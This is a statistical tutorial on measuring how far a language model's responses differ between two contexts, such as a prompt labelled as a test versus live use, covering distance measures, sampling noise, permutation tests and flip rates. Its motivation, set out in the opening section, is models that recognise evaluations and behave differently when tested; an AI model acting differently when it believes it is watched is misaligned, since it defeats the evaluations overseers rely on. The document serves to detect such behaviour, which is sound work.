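# Measuring how far a language model's outputs differ between two contexts

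## Two contexts, one task, and two sets of outputs

A language model receives a prompt and produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The response depends on the task in the prompt, but it can also depend on circumstances that don't change the task. For example, a line at the top may label the exchange a test in one version of the prompt and live use in another. Two such versions form a *context pair*. The *context effect* is the change in the distribution of the same model's responses caused by the change of circumstance. Some measures of it subtract one refusal rate from another, and others estimate a distance between two probability distributions over whole texts. These measures aren't interchangeable, because on the same data one can be zero and another near its maximum.

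Most people who make the comparison want to know whether tests predict live use. Developers test a model before release and infer how it will act afterwards, but that inference fails if the model acts differently when a prompt looks like a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, count this among the main limits of ordinary pre-release evaluations. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, collect published cases, including an Anthropic finding of internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The evidence on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work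 by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models stated that they were under test, with little effect on their behaviour. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that one model refused less often when they presented a task as hypothetical instead of real. The same measures would work equally well for other changes of context, such as a change in the user's stated profession.

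### One prompt, many possible responses

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

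The *output distribution* is the collection of these probabilities, one for each possible response, at fixed sampling settings. It is too large to write out. Qwen, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*), which allows roughly $10^{518}$ different sequences of 100 tokens. Studies therefore work from samples.

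The number of outputs sampled in each context matters a good deal. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a common procedure of querying the model once, modifying the prompt, querying once more and comparing the two answers. They object that each answer is a single draw, so the two might well have differed without the modification. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, shows how often this happens with refusals. He put 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one label. The 20 runs mixed four temperatures, so random draws alone don't account for the whole figure. But in the five runs per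 request at the highest temperature, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests still drew more than one label.

### What a study collects

The basic unit is the *item*, a single task that the model receives in both contexts. For each item, the experimenter writes prompts for context A and context B, ideally in several wordings, and samples several responses to each wording. Each response is therefore indexed by item, context, wording and sample number.

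| Index | What changes along it | What the analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The task | Whether an effect holds across tasks or sits in a few of them |
| Context | The circumstance under study | The effect itself |
| Wording | The phrasing, with meaning and context constant | How far any rewording moves the responses |
| Sample | Only the random draw | How far the responses vary when nothing changes |

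Testing a hundred items in two contexts, with four wordings of each item and 20 samples of each wording, takes 16,000 responses. Studies often cut back on wordings and samples, but without several of each it is hard to tell whether a difference between contexts is larger than the differences that rewording or resampling would produce anyway.

Everything except the context has to stay constant, including the inference engine (the software that runs a model's weights). Price and colleagues point out that two engines can serve "the same model" with noticeably different output distributions, because of batching or low-level numerical choices. If an experimenter collects outputs for context A from one provider and for context B from another, the measured difference may come partly from the providers. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that auditors record the model version, access date, sampling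 parameters and any tool configuration, partly to guard against unannounced updates during a study.

A prompt that announces live use may not convince the model. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models with an explicit deployment notice in their system prompt still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the setup. Comparing outputs under two labels therefore measures the effect of the labels, which may reveal little about how the model would act if it took the exchange for real use. A small difference could mean that the model acts alike in both situations or that it took both prompts for tests. Where real use is varied, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest building several versions of the live-use context to check that the result doesn't depend on one debatable choice.

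### The running example

Suppose the model gives 20 responses in each context to one wording of one item. Context A presents the task as a test, and context B presents it as live use. Each response is a refusal, compliance or a question to the user.

| Response | Context A | Context B | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 12 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Complies | 6 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
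| Asks a question | 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The numbers are invented, but similar splits do occur. One of the less stable prompts in Larsen's data, a request for a copyrighted passage, produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliant answers in 20 runs.

The example also shows why comparing one response per context can mislead. If the shares are the true probabilities, one response from A and one from B will have different labels 63.5% of the time, which is also the rate for two responses from B. A disagreement rate of 63.5% is therefore not evidence that the context had an effect. Counting disagreements between single responses, on any number of items like this one, would give the same expected count as running context B twice.

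### Three distances between the two columns

Write $P$ for the shares in context A and $Q$ for the shares in context B. The *total variation distance* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.25$$

TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, where an event can be a single label or a group of labels. Here that event is refusal, at 0.60 against 0.35, and the event "anything except a refusal" gives the same difference. TV runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no response in common. Price and colleagues note that a bound on TV also bounds how far the two distributions can differ on any fixed evaluation metric, which makes TV fairly easy to interpret.

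The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with draws from the first distribution supplying the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.323 - 0.122 - 0.069 \approx 0.13$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The refusal term is positive because refusals are more common in A, and the other two are negative because compliance and questions are less common there. The total is never negative. The order of the distributions generally matters, because $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ measures how surprising A's responses would be to someone who expected B's, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures the reverse. In the running example, both directions happen to give 0.132.

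A worse problem is that a small change to the data can make KL divergence infinite. Suppose the four questions in context B had been compliance instead, so that B reads 7, 13 and 0. A still contains two questions, but B assigns them probability zero, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite. KL in the reverse direction is only 0.31 nats, and TV is 0.35. With 20 samples per context, an empty cell will often be due to chance, and analysts commonly add a small pseudocount to every cell to keep the result finite. The result then depends partly on the size of the pseudocount, which is one of Price and colleagues' reasons for preferring TV.

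The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) gives it as

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

For the running example, $M$ is (0.475, 0.375, 0.15). The KL divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from $M$ are both about 0.033, and so is their average, the JSD. Any response that occurs in either context has positive probability under $M$, so every ratio is finite. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't change the JSD. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) adds that the JSD never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, and that its square root is a metric (so it obeys the triangle inequality). In the variant with 7, 13 and 0, where KL was infinite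 in one direction, the JSD is 0.084. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1 and turn 0.033 nats into 0.047 bits, so a published value is hard to interpret without its unit.

The discussion so far concerns a single item. With many items, the analyst can compute a distance for each and average them, or pool the responses and compute one distance, and the two methods can give very different results. For example, if a second item has the running example's counts with the contexts swapped, both contexts have pooled counts of 19, 15 and 6, so every distance is zero, but the average TV across items is 0.25. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, state the general rule, called joint convexity, that the divergence between two averaged distributions is never larger than the average of the separate divergences. *Failure of contextual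 invariance in large language models* (2026) reduces each response to whether the model produced a feminine pronoun, computes KL between contexts for each sentence template, and averages over templates. Averaging the separate distances keeps opposite changes from cancelling, but sampling noise pushes every item's value above zero.

The pooled route is easy to apply to published tables. Over 2,587 matched pairs, Nayan and colleagues report hard refusals in 16.5% of responses under the real framing and 10.7% under the hypothetical one, with more ambiguous answers under the hypothetical framing making up most of the difference. TV on their four categories is 0.058. They also report that responses flipped in both directions between refusal and compliance, about twice as often towards compliance. These flips partly cancel out in the pooled figure.

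### What a reduction can hide

The running example drastically simplifies forty texts by reducing them to counts of three labels (refusal, compliance and question). Every measure either makes a reduction like this or works with the whole token sequence. A refusal rate reduces each response to one label, a judge model may reduce it to a score from 1 to 10, and an embedding reduces it to a vector of numbers that lies close to the vectors of similar texts.

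A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* says what a reduction can do to the distance. Let $f$ be any rule that turns a response into something simpler, and let $P_f$ and $Q_f$ be the distributions of the simplified responses. Then

$$D(P_f, Q_f) \le D(P, Q)$$

Applying $f$ can't increase TV, because any event defined by labels is also an event about full responses. For example, the label "refusal" corresponds to the set of texts that $f$ labels as refusals. The largest gap over label events therefore can't exceed the largest gap over all events. Gerchinovitz and colleagues state the inequality for all f-divergences, which are averages of a convex function of the probability ratio. These include TV and KL, and *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* writes JSD in the same form. The rule $f$ can also be random, as when a judge model samples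 its verdicts. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) covers this case because it states the result for any channel, meaning any fixed random process from inputs to outputs.

Merging labels in the running example shows the size of the loss.

| Labels kept | TV | KL, A to B (nats) | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses / complies / asks | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.033 |
| Refuses or not | 0.25 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
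| Complies or not | 0.15 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
| Asks or not | 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

Tracking only refusals captures almost all of the difference, because the contexts differ most in how often the model refuses. Tracking only questions would capture less than half the TV and under a third of the KL. Average scores can also understate the difference. If a judge scores responses between 0 and 1, the gap between the two mean scores is at most the TV between the full output distributions. A difference in labels or scores therefore gives a lower bound on the difference in the underlying text (setting sampling error aside), but the absence of one gives no upper bound. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, which uses only similarity scores between responses. A null result means the test detected no shift in those scores, but the text distributions may still differ.

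The same rule must apply in both contexts. If a judge grades one response more leniently because it sees the word "test" in the prompt, it has applied two rules, and the labels can differ even where the responses don't. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this requirement measurement invariance, meaning that the score of a given response to a given task should not depend on the context it came from, unless context is part of the property under study.

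Keeping more of the text isn't always better, because finer measures also pick up differences that nobody cares about. For example, if every refusal in context A began "I can't" and every refusal in context B began "I cannot", with the counts otherwise unchanged, splitting the refusal label by its opening words would raise TV from 0.25 to 0.60 and JSD from 0.033 to 0.345, and would make KL infinite in both directions. The user would still get a refusal exactly as often as before. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two medical answers, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which recommend the same treatment but may have quite different probabilities. TV and KL over whole responses count such rewordings in full. Computing them requires token probabilities or a trained classifier, since few long responses ever repeat exactly.

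## Differences that random sampling produces on its own

The counts in the running example come from 20 draws per context, and another 20 draws from each prompt would almost certainly give different counts. *Resampling noise* is the difference between two batches of responses to one unchanged prompt. This noise averages out to zero in a signed measure, such as the refusal rate in A minus the refusal rate in B, but not in an unsigned measure, which has no negative values to offset the positive ones. A *plug-in* estimate puts sample shares straight into the formula for a distance. Plug-in estimates of TV, KL and JSD are positive on average even when the context has no effect.

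### How large a difference chance produces

Suppose the model refuses with probability $p$ in both contexts, and the experimenter samples $n$ responses in each. Each observed refusal rate has variance $p(1-p)/n$, so the difference between the two has mean zero and variance $2p(1-p)/n$. If that difference is roughly normal, its average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.80) times its standard deviation:

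$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat p_A - \hat p_B| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and 10 responses per context, this comes to 0.18 (the exact binomial value is 0.176). Two identical contexts will therefore differ by about 18 percentage points on average. Halving this difference takes four times as many responses.

Finer labels raise the chance level of TV because each extra label adds noise to the sum. For JSD with $k$ labels, the approximation behind the chi-squared test gives a chance level of about $(k-1)/(4n)$ nats. The table applies these formulas to two identical contexts. The last two columns use the pooled shares from the running example (0.475, 0.375 and 0.15).

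| Responses per context | Refusal gap, $p = 0.5$ | TV, three labels | JSD, three labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

The running example had a TV of 0.25 and a JSD of 0.033 nats. With 20 responses per context, random sampling would produce most of both values even if the context had no effect. The refusal gap alone isn't much stronger evidence of an effect. If the context made no difference, the best estimate of the common refusal rate is 19 out of 40, or 0.475, and the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.475 \times 0.525 / 20} \approx 0.16$. The observed gap of 0.25 is 1.6 standard errors from zero. A 95% interval for the true gap runs from about −0.05 to 0.55, so one item at this sample size gives little evidence that the context changes the refusal rate.

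Adding items doesn't remove the bias. Averaging the absolute gap over 1,000 items with $p = 0.5$ and 10 responses per context gives about 0.18, with a very small error bar, even when nothing has changed.

### Comparing a context with itself

The most direct remedy is to measure the distance that random sampling produces on its own. The experimenter samples a second batch from context A and computes the distance between the two A batches, using the same code and number of responses as in the A–B comparison, then repeats this for B. The A–B distance is evidence of a difference between the contexts only if it exceeds these same-context distances. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of check at temperature 0.7, although its main comparison is with paraphrases. An effect larger than resampling noise could still come from the change of wording alone.

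Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. They measured how far the distribution of verdicts varies with the wording of the prompt, using squared distances between distributions. As a control, they used several prompts that were identical byte for byte, so the true variation was zero. With two calls for each combination of prompt and answer order, the plug-in estimate for a Qwen model was still 0.0406. The estimate shrank as they added calls, as their formula for the bias predicts.

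If collecting new samples is impractical, the experimenter can split A's 20 responses in half and measure the distance between the halves. This same-context distance is for batches of 10, so it is about 1.4 times as large as it would be for batches of 20. The fair comparison is with the distance between half of A's responses and half of B's. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate less noisy, but it adds no independent evidence because every split reuses the same 20 responses.

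Splitting the data can also keep chance from inflating the estimate of TV. TV is the largest gap over all events, and the largest gap in a sample is partly due to chance. The analyst can pick the event with the largest gap in one half of the data, then measure that event's gap in the other half. On average, this estimate can't exceed the true TV.

### Subtracting the bias

The bias in squared distances can be corrected exactly. The squared distance between two sets of shares is the probability that two A responses have the same label, plus the probability that two B responses do, minus twice the probability that an A response and a B response do. The plug-in estimate is too high on average because it also compares each response with itself, which always gives a match. Counting only pairs of distinct responses removes this bias.

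In the running example, distinct pairs agree 43.2% of the time within A and 33.2% within B, and pairs across the two contexts agree 36.5% of the time. The corrected squared distance is $0.432 + 0.332 - 2 \times 0.365 \approx 0.033$, compared with a plug-in value of 0.095, so about two thirds of the plug-in value was bias.

Feng and colleagues use this kind of correction, and in their identical-prompt control it lowers the estimate from 0.0406 to −0.0053. Some negative estimates are expected when the true squared distance is zero, because an estimator that is right on average needs values below zero to balance those above it. Setting the negative values to zero before averaging over items would bring the bias back.

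The correction can also change which of two models looks more sensitive. On a matched set of items, the plug-in estimates of prompt sensitivity were 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma-3, and the corrected estimates were 0.005 and 0.018. Qwen's verdicts varied more from call to call, which inflated its plug-in score more. The reversal remains after accounting for call-to-call noise, but an interval that also accounts for the choice of items just includes zero. Any ranking of models by the size of a context effect could have the same problem, because the noisier model will tend to look more sensitive to context even with equal sample sizes.

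TV has no exact correction of this sort, because the expected value of any statistic computed from a fixed number of draws is a polynomial in the underlying probabilities, and an absolute difference is not. Analysts can subtract an estimated chance level. This is reasonable when the true difference is small but subtracts too much when it is large, because noise is then unlikely to change the sign of the difference.

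### The permutation test

A *permutation test* avoids the need for a formula. If the context has no effect, the labels "A" and "B" on the responses are arbitrary, and shuffling them should produce distances similar to the observed one. For one item the procedure is:

1. Compute the chosen measure on the real labels.
2. Pool all the responses, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the measure again.
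3. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.
4. Report the p-value

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}$$

The added 1 counts the real arrangement, which is one of the possible shuffles. It keeps the p-value above zero, and with 99 shuffles the smallest possible value is 0.01. The shuffled distances have the same upward bias as the real one, so the test works for unsigned measures without correction.

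For the running example, we can count every arrangement instead of sampling them. The refusal gap is 0.25 or more in 20% of arrangements, and the three-label TV is 0.25 or more in 30%. TV reaches 0.25 more often because a chance difference in any of the labels can raise it.

Shuffling is especially useful for TV because the TV between two samples from one source has no general limiting distribution. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) builds the null distribution by shuffling for this reason. (The paper defines TV as the largest gap on any single outcome, which can be smaller than TV as defined here.) The paper compares sets of a million texts, and at that size even trivial differences are nearly always statistically significant. A small p-value is evidence that some difference exists, but the size of the difference needs a separate estimate.

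Rauba and colleagues apply the test to distances based on similarity scores between responses, and their results show that a raw distance is not enough to establish an effect. They asked GPT-4 a medical question with and without an instruction to act in a particular role. Four medical roles gave divergences of 0.20 to 0.25, none significant, while "comedian" gave 0.32 with $p < 0.001$. A reader who saw only the 0.22 for "doctor" might well have mistaken it for an effect. Their full table has 72 combinations of role and model, of which 18 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, so they recommend a stricter threshold when testing many changes at once.

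The test assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that if there is no effect, every ordering of the pooled responses is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanged prompt meet this assumption. Similarity scores aren't exchangeable because each response enters many of them, so Rauba and colleagues shuffle the responses and recompute the scores each time. Collecting all of A's responses on Monday and all of B's on Friday would also break the assumption if the provider updated the model in between. With several items or wordings, the shuffle has to stay within each item and wording to keep differences between tasks out of the null distribution.

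### Responses from one item say little about other items

Shuffling within items tests whether the context affects any item in the study. A strong effect on three items out of a hundred can be enough to reject the hypothesis that it affects none. Most people want to know what the context does to tasks of this kind in general, and for that question the items are themselves a sample of those tasks.

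Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the statistics on the assumption that the questions in an evaluation come from a much larger population of possible questions. His paper compares two models on the same questions, but the method carries over to one model in two contexts. The analyst computes one difference $d_i$ per item (the mean score in A minus the mean score in B) and takes the standard error from the spread of these differences across the $n$ items:

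$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. Working with differences cancels whatever makes an item provoke refusals in both contexts.

Treating every response as an independent observation can understate the standard error. For example, a test might have 20 items with 50 responses per item in each context, an average refusal gap of 0.05, and true gaps that vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.20. Pooling the 1,000 responses per context gives a standard error of about 0.022, which makes the gap look significant. The item-level standard error is about 0.05, as large as the gap itself. Collecting more responses per item would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 items.

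Items can also be related to each other. For example, the reading test DROP has many questions about each passage. Miller reports that a real model's standard error on DROP was 0.44 points when he treated questions as independent and 1.34 when he clustered them by passage. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.74 between problems built from the same template in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. With $V$ problems per template and a correlation of $\rho$, the paper widens the interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}$, which is about 2 for five problems per template. A study that writes 10 scenarios and generates 20 variants of each should therefore cluster by scenario. The correlation may be lower for context differences than for raw scores, because part of what the variants share cancels, but this should be checked in a pilot.

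Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that error bars from rerunning the whole evaluation several times reflect only the randomness of the answers, not the choice of questions. They are appropriate if only these specific questions matter.

### More items or more samples per item

Miller's sample-size formula separates the two sources of noise. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the true effect across items, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ the average variance between responses to one item in each context, and $K$ the number of responses per item and context. To detect an average effect of $\delta$ with 80% probability at the 5% level, the study needs

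$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K}{\delta^2}$$

items. The table below uses invented but plausible values: an effect of 5 percentage points, true effects that vary between items with a standard deviation of 0.14 ($\omega^2 = 0.02$), and refusal probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes each $\sigma^2$ equal to 1/6.

| Responses per item and context | Items needed | Total responses |
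|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,110 | 2,220 |
| 5 | 273 | 2,730 |
| 20 | 116 | 4,640 |
| 100 | 74 | 14,800 |

If new items cost nothing, sampling one response per item in each context is the most efficient design for estimating an average signed effect. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for single models' scores on coding problems, but adds that good new problems do have a cost. In its data, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one generation, and using somewhat more repeats than the optimal number does little harm.

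Published advice on whether to sample more items or more answers per item seems to conflict, mostly, I think, because the studies estimate different things. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in a multiple-choice benchmark to items, and the best plan there is to spend the budget on new items until they run out and then on new prompt wordings. Wang finds that the randomness of the answers usually outweighs the choice of questions, so averaging more answers per question makes a comparison much more sensitive. Item difficulty dominates the uncertainty in a single score but largely cancels in a paired comparison, which is what Wang studies. A context comparison is also paired, and it uses one model, so it probably resembles Wang's case more closely. However, his data come only from tests with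 right answers, and the effect of a test label on refusals might vary much more from item to item.

Unsigned measures need repeated responses whatever the budget, because single responses can't show an effect on one item. The distinct-pair correction needs at least two responses, and a permutation test on a single item needs considerably more.

### Reusing the same random numbers

Using the same random numbers in both runs also removes some of the noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares two models this way. One standard way to sample a token is to draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each token, add it to that token's log probability, and pick the token with the highest total. If both runs use the same numbers, they pick the same token whenever their probabilities are equal, and they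 tend to when the probabilities are close.

This *coupled sampling* does not change the output distribution of either run, so the expected difference in scores stays the same. The variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two scores. If the running example were a one-token choice between refusing and not refusing, with true refusal probabilities of 0.60 in A and 0.35 in B, every random draw that led to a refusal in B would also lead to one in A. The two outputs would then differ in 25% of pairs, compared with 53% for independent draws. With 20 pairs, the standard error would fall from 0.15 to 0.10, so coupling would need 60% fewer samples than independent draws to reach the same precision.

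Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare two small Llama models on computer science questions, and up to 75% fewer for models that were more alike. For very different models, the scores were essentially uncorrelated and there was no reduction. These results are for pairs of models. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) reuses recorded random numbers after changing a single model's prompt, but it does so to generate altered versions of student essays, not to measure a context effect. A reduction is plausible for pairs of contexts, since the same model with a slightly different prompt should give similar probabilities, but it will probably be smaller for long responses. Once the two responses differ by a token, the model continues each from different text, so the shared random numbers are applied to less and less similar probabilities.

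Coupling removes only part of the resampling noise, and variation between items and the effect of wording remain. Coupling also changes what a count of disagreements between paired responses means, as the drop from 53% to 25% shows, so it works best for measuring differences between averages. The statistical analysis has to keep coupled responses together, and the method requires control over the sampler, which most commercial interfaces don't offer.

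### Temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software pick the most likely token at every step, but this mostly hides the problem. If the model's choice came down to one token, the running example at temperature 0 would show refusal every time in A and compliance every time in B, so a TV of 0.25 would become 1. Refusal probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55 would both become certain refusal, hiding a real difference. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can turn noise that more samples per item would average away into variation between items, which more samples per item wouldn't reduce. In his example, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between items triples.

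Feng and colleagues observed something similar in practice when they lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0. Its corrected sensitivity to prompt wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054, but the plug-in estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures because the rise in sensitivity happened to offset the fall in bias. Two calls with an identical prompt gave different verdicts about 35% of the time at temperature 1 and about 0.6% of the time at temperature 0. These verdicts were short, and small numerical differences between runs have many more chances to change a token in longer responses. Temperature 0 is the right setting for studying a system that runs at temperature 0, but the experimenter should still run each prompt more than once.

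## Differences in refusal and action rates

The simplest way to compare two contexts is to count how often the model does one particular thing in each, such as refusing a request or deleting a file. We call the probabilities of that behaviour in the two contexts $p_A$ and $p_B$. The observed shares estimate these probabilities if the labels are right, but a judge that mislabels refusals distorts every measure below. There are several ways to compare two rates, and they can rank two effects differently when the rates are near 0% or 100%.

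### Difference, ratio and log-odds

The *rate difference* is $p_A - p_B$ and the *rate ratio* is $p_A / p_B$. The *log-odds difference* uses the odds of the behaviour, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}$$

The first row of the table is the refusal rate from the running example, and the other rows are invented.

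| Rate in A | Rate in B | Difference | Ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 20 | 3.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.019 | 1.02 | 3.01 |

The first row has the largest difference, the third has the largest ratio, and the third and fourth tie for the largest log-odds difference. The ratio also depends on which behaviour the analyst counts. If a model refuses 99.9% of the time in A and 98% in B, the ratio of refusal rates is 1.02, but the ratio of non-refusal rates (0.1% and 2%) is 0.05. Counting non-refusals instead of refusals changes only the sign of the log-odds difference.

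Differences and ratios can also rank gaps in opposite orders in real data. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT traffic and on a simulated version of it. A detector classed 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.12% of the simulated ones as tests. The model's reasoning stated that it was in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of the real conversations and 0.007% of the simulated ones. The first gap is larger by difference (0.26 against 0.011 percentage points), but the second is larger by ratio (2.6 against 1.05).

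The difference in rates is usually the most useful measure for predicting consequences, because multiplying it by the number of requests gives the number of extra refusals. The mean of the differences across items also equals the difference between the mean rates, which isn't true of log-odds. If one item's rate goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and another's goes from 0.5 to 0.1, both have a log-odds difference of 2.20, but the mean rate goes from 0.7 to 0.3, a log-odds difference of only 1.69.

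Ratios suit rare behaviours, where a twentyfold increase can look trivial when reported as a difference. Williams and colleagues mostly report ratios because they care about large multiplicative errors in the expected frequency of a harm. However, the ratio is undefined when the second context has no events. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, a medical paper, lists several remedies, including reporting only the absolute difference or adding a small correction to the counts. Williams and colleagues estimate the rate of $K$ events in $N$ trials as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$. If the model refuses in 2 of 20 trials in the first context and 0 of 20 in the second, this gives a ratio of 5. Using $(K+1)/(N+2)$ instead gives 3, so at this sample size the ratio depends heavily on the correction.

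The average difference also depends on how many borderline items the test set contains. A log-odds increase of 1 moves a rate of 0.50 to 0.73 but a rate of 0.01 only to 0.027. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked ten models to judge short moral scenarios, then replayed each conversation with and without a line in which the user disagreed. The user's opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on items where a model's 21 earlier answers were split than on items where they all agreed. It made Sonnet 5 change its answer 92 points more often on its ten borderline items but only 25.5 points more often over the whole set. A test set with few borderline items would therefore show a small average effect even for a model that is easy to sway on those items.

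### Changes in opposite directions

Suppose a test label raises the refusal rate by 0.3 on half the items, such as dangerous requests, and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, such as harmless ones. The net difference is 0, but the mean absolute difference is 0.3. The net difference is appropriate for predicting the total number of refusals, but it is badly misleading about whether the test predicts behaviour on any particular task.

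The mean absolute difference ignores sign, so resampling noise inflates it. The distinct-pair correction for squared distances removes this bias. For a yes-or-no label, half the corrected distance equals the squared effect on average. If every item's rate rises or falls by 0.3, the squared effect is 0.09 for each item, and the square root of the average over items approaches 0.3 with enough data.

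### The flip rate

Many studies report the *flip rate*, the share of items on which the label differs between the two contexts, usually with one response in each. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel, because both count as flips. But the flip rate also includes differences due to random sampling. If the model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, two independent responses to that same prompt disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$.

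In the running example, if we sample one response from A and one from B, the probability that exactly one is a refusal (the flip rate) is $0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.53$. If the context made no difference and both refusal rates were 0.475, the flip rate would still be about 0.50, so the gap of 25 percentage points between the refusal rates adds only about 3 points to the flip rate.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the exact relation for a yes-or-no action:

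$$\text{flip rate} = \tfrac12\big[2p_A(1-p_A) + 2p_B(1-p_B)\big] + (p_A - p_B)^2$$

The term with the factor of one half is the average of the two chance levels, here 0.4675, and the squared effect adds 0.0625. An effect of 0.10 would add only 0.01. Detecting an effect through the flip rate therefore requires a much larger sample. If every item resembled the running example, with one response per context, a study would need about 60 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the signed difference at the 5% level. It would need about 500 items to detect the same effect through the flip rate, even if the experimenter knew the average of the two chance levels exactly.

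The chance level has to be measured in both contexts. If the refusal rate is 0.60 in one context and 0.90 in the other, the flip rate between them is 42%, which is lower than the 48% expected between repeated samples in the first context. An analyst who measured chance only in the first context might conclude that the change of context made the model more consistent.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a language model acting as a clinical agent takes different actions by chance alone. They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each with nothing changed and recorded six yes-or-no actions. Overall, the action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2% for escalation to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither vendor nor disclosed size predicted which models would be less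 stable. Researchers therefore need to measure the chance rate for each model and action, at the sampling settings used in their study.

Yang and colleagues point out that the flip rate at temperature 0 misses any shift in probability that doesn't cross the decision boundary.

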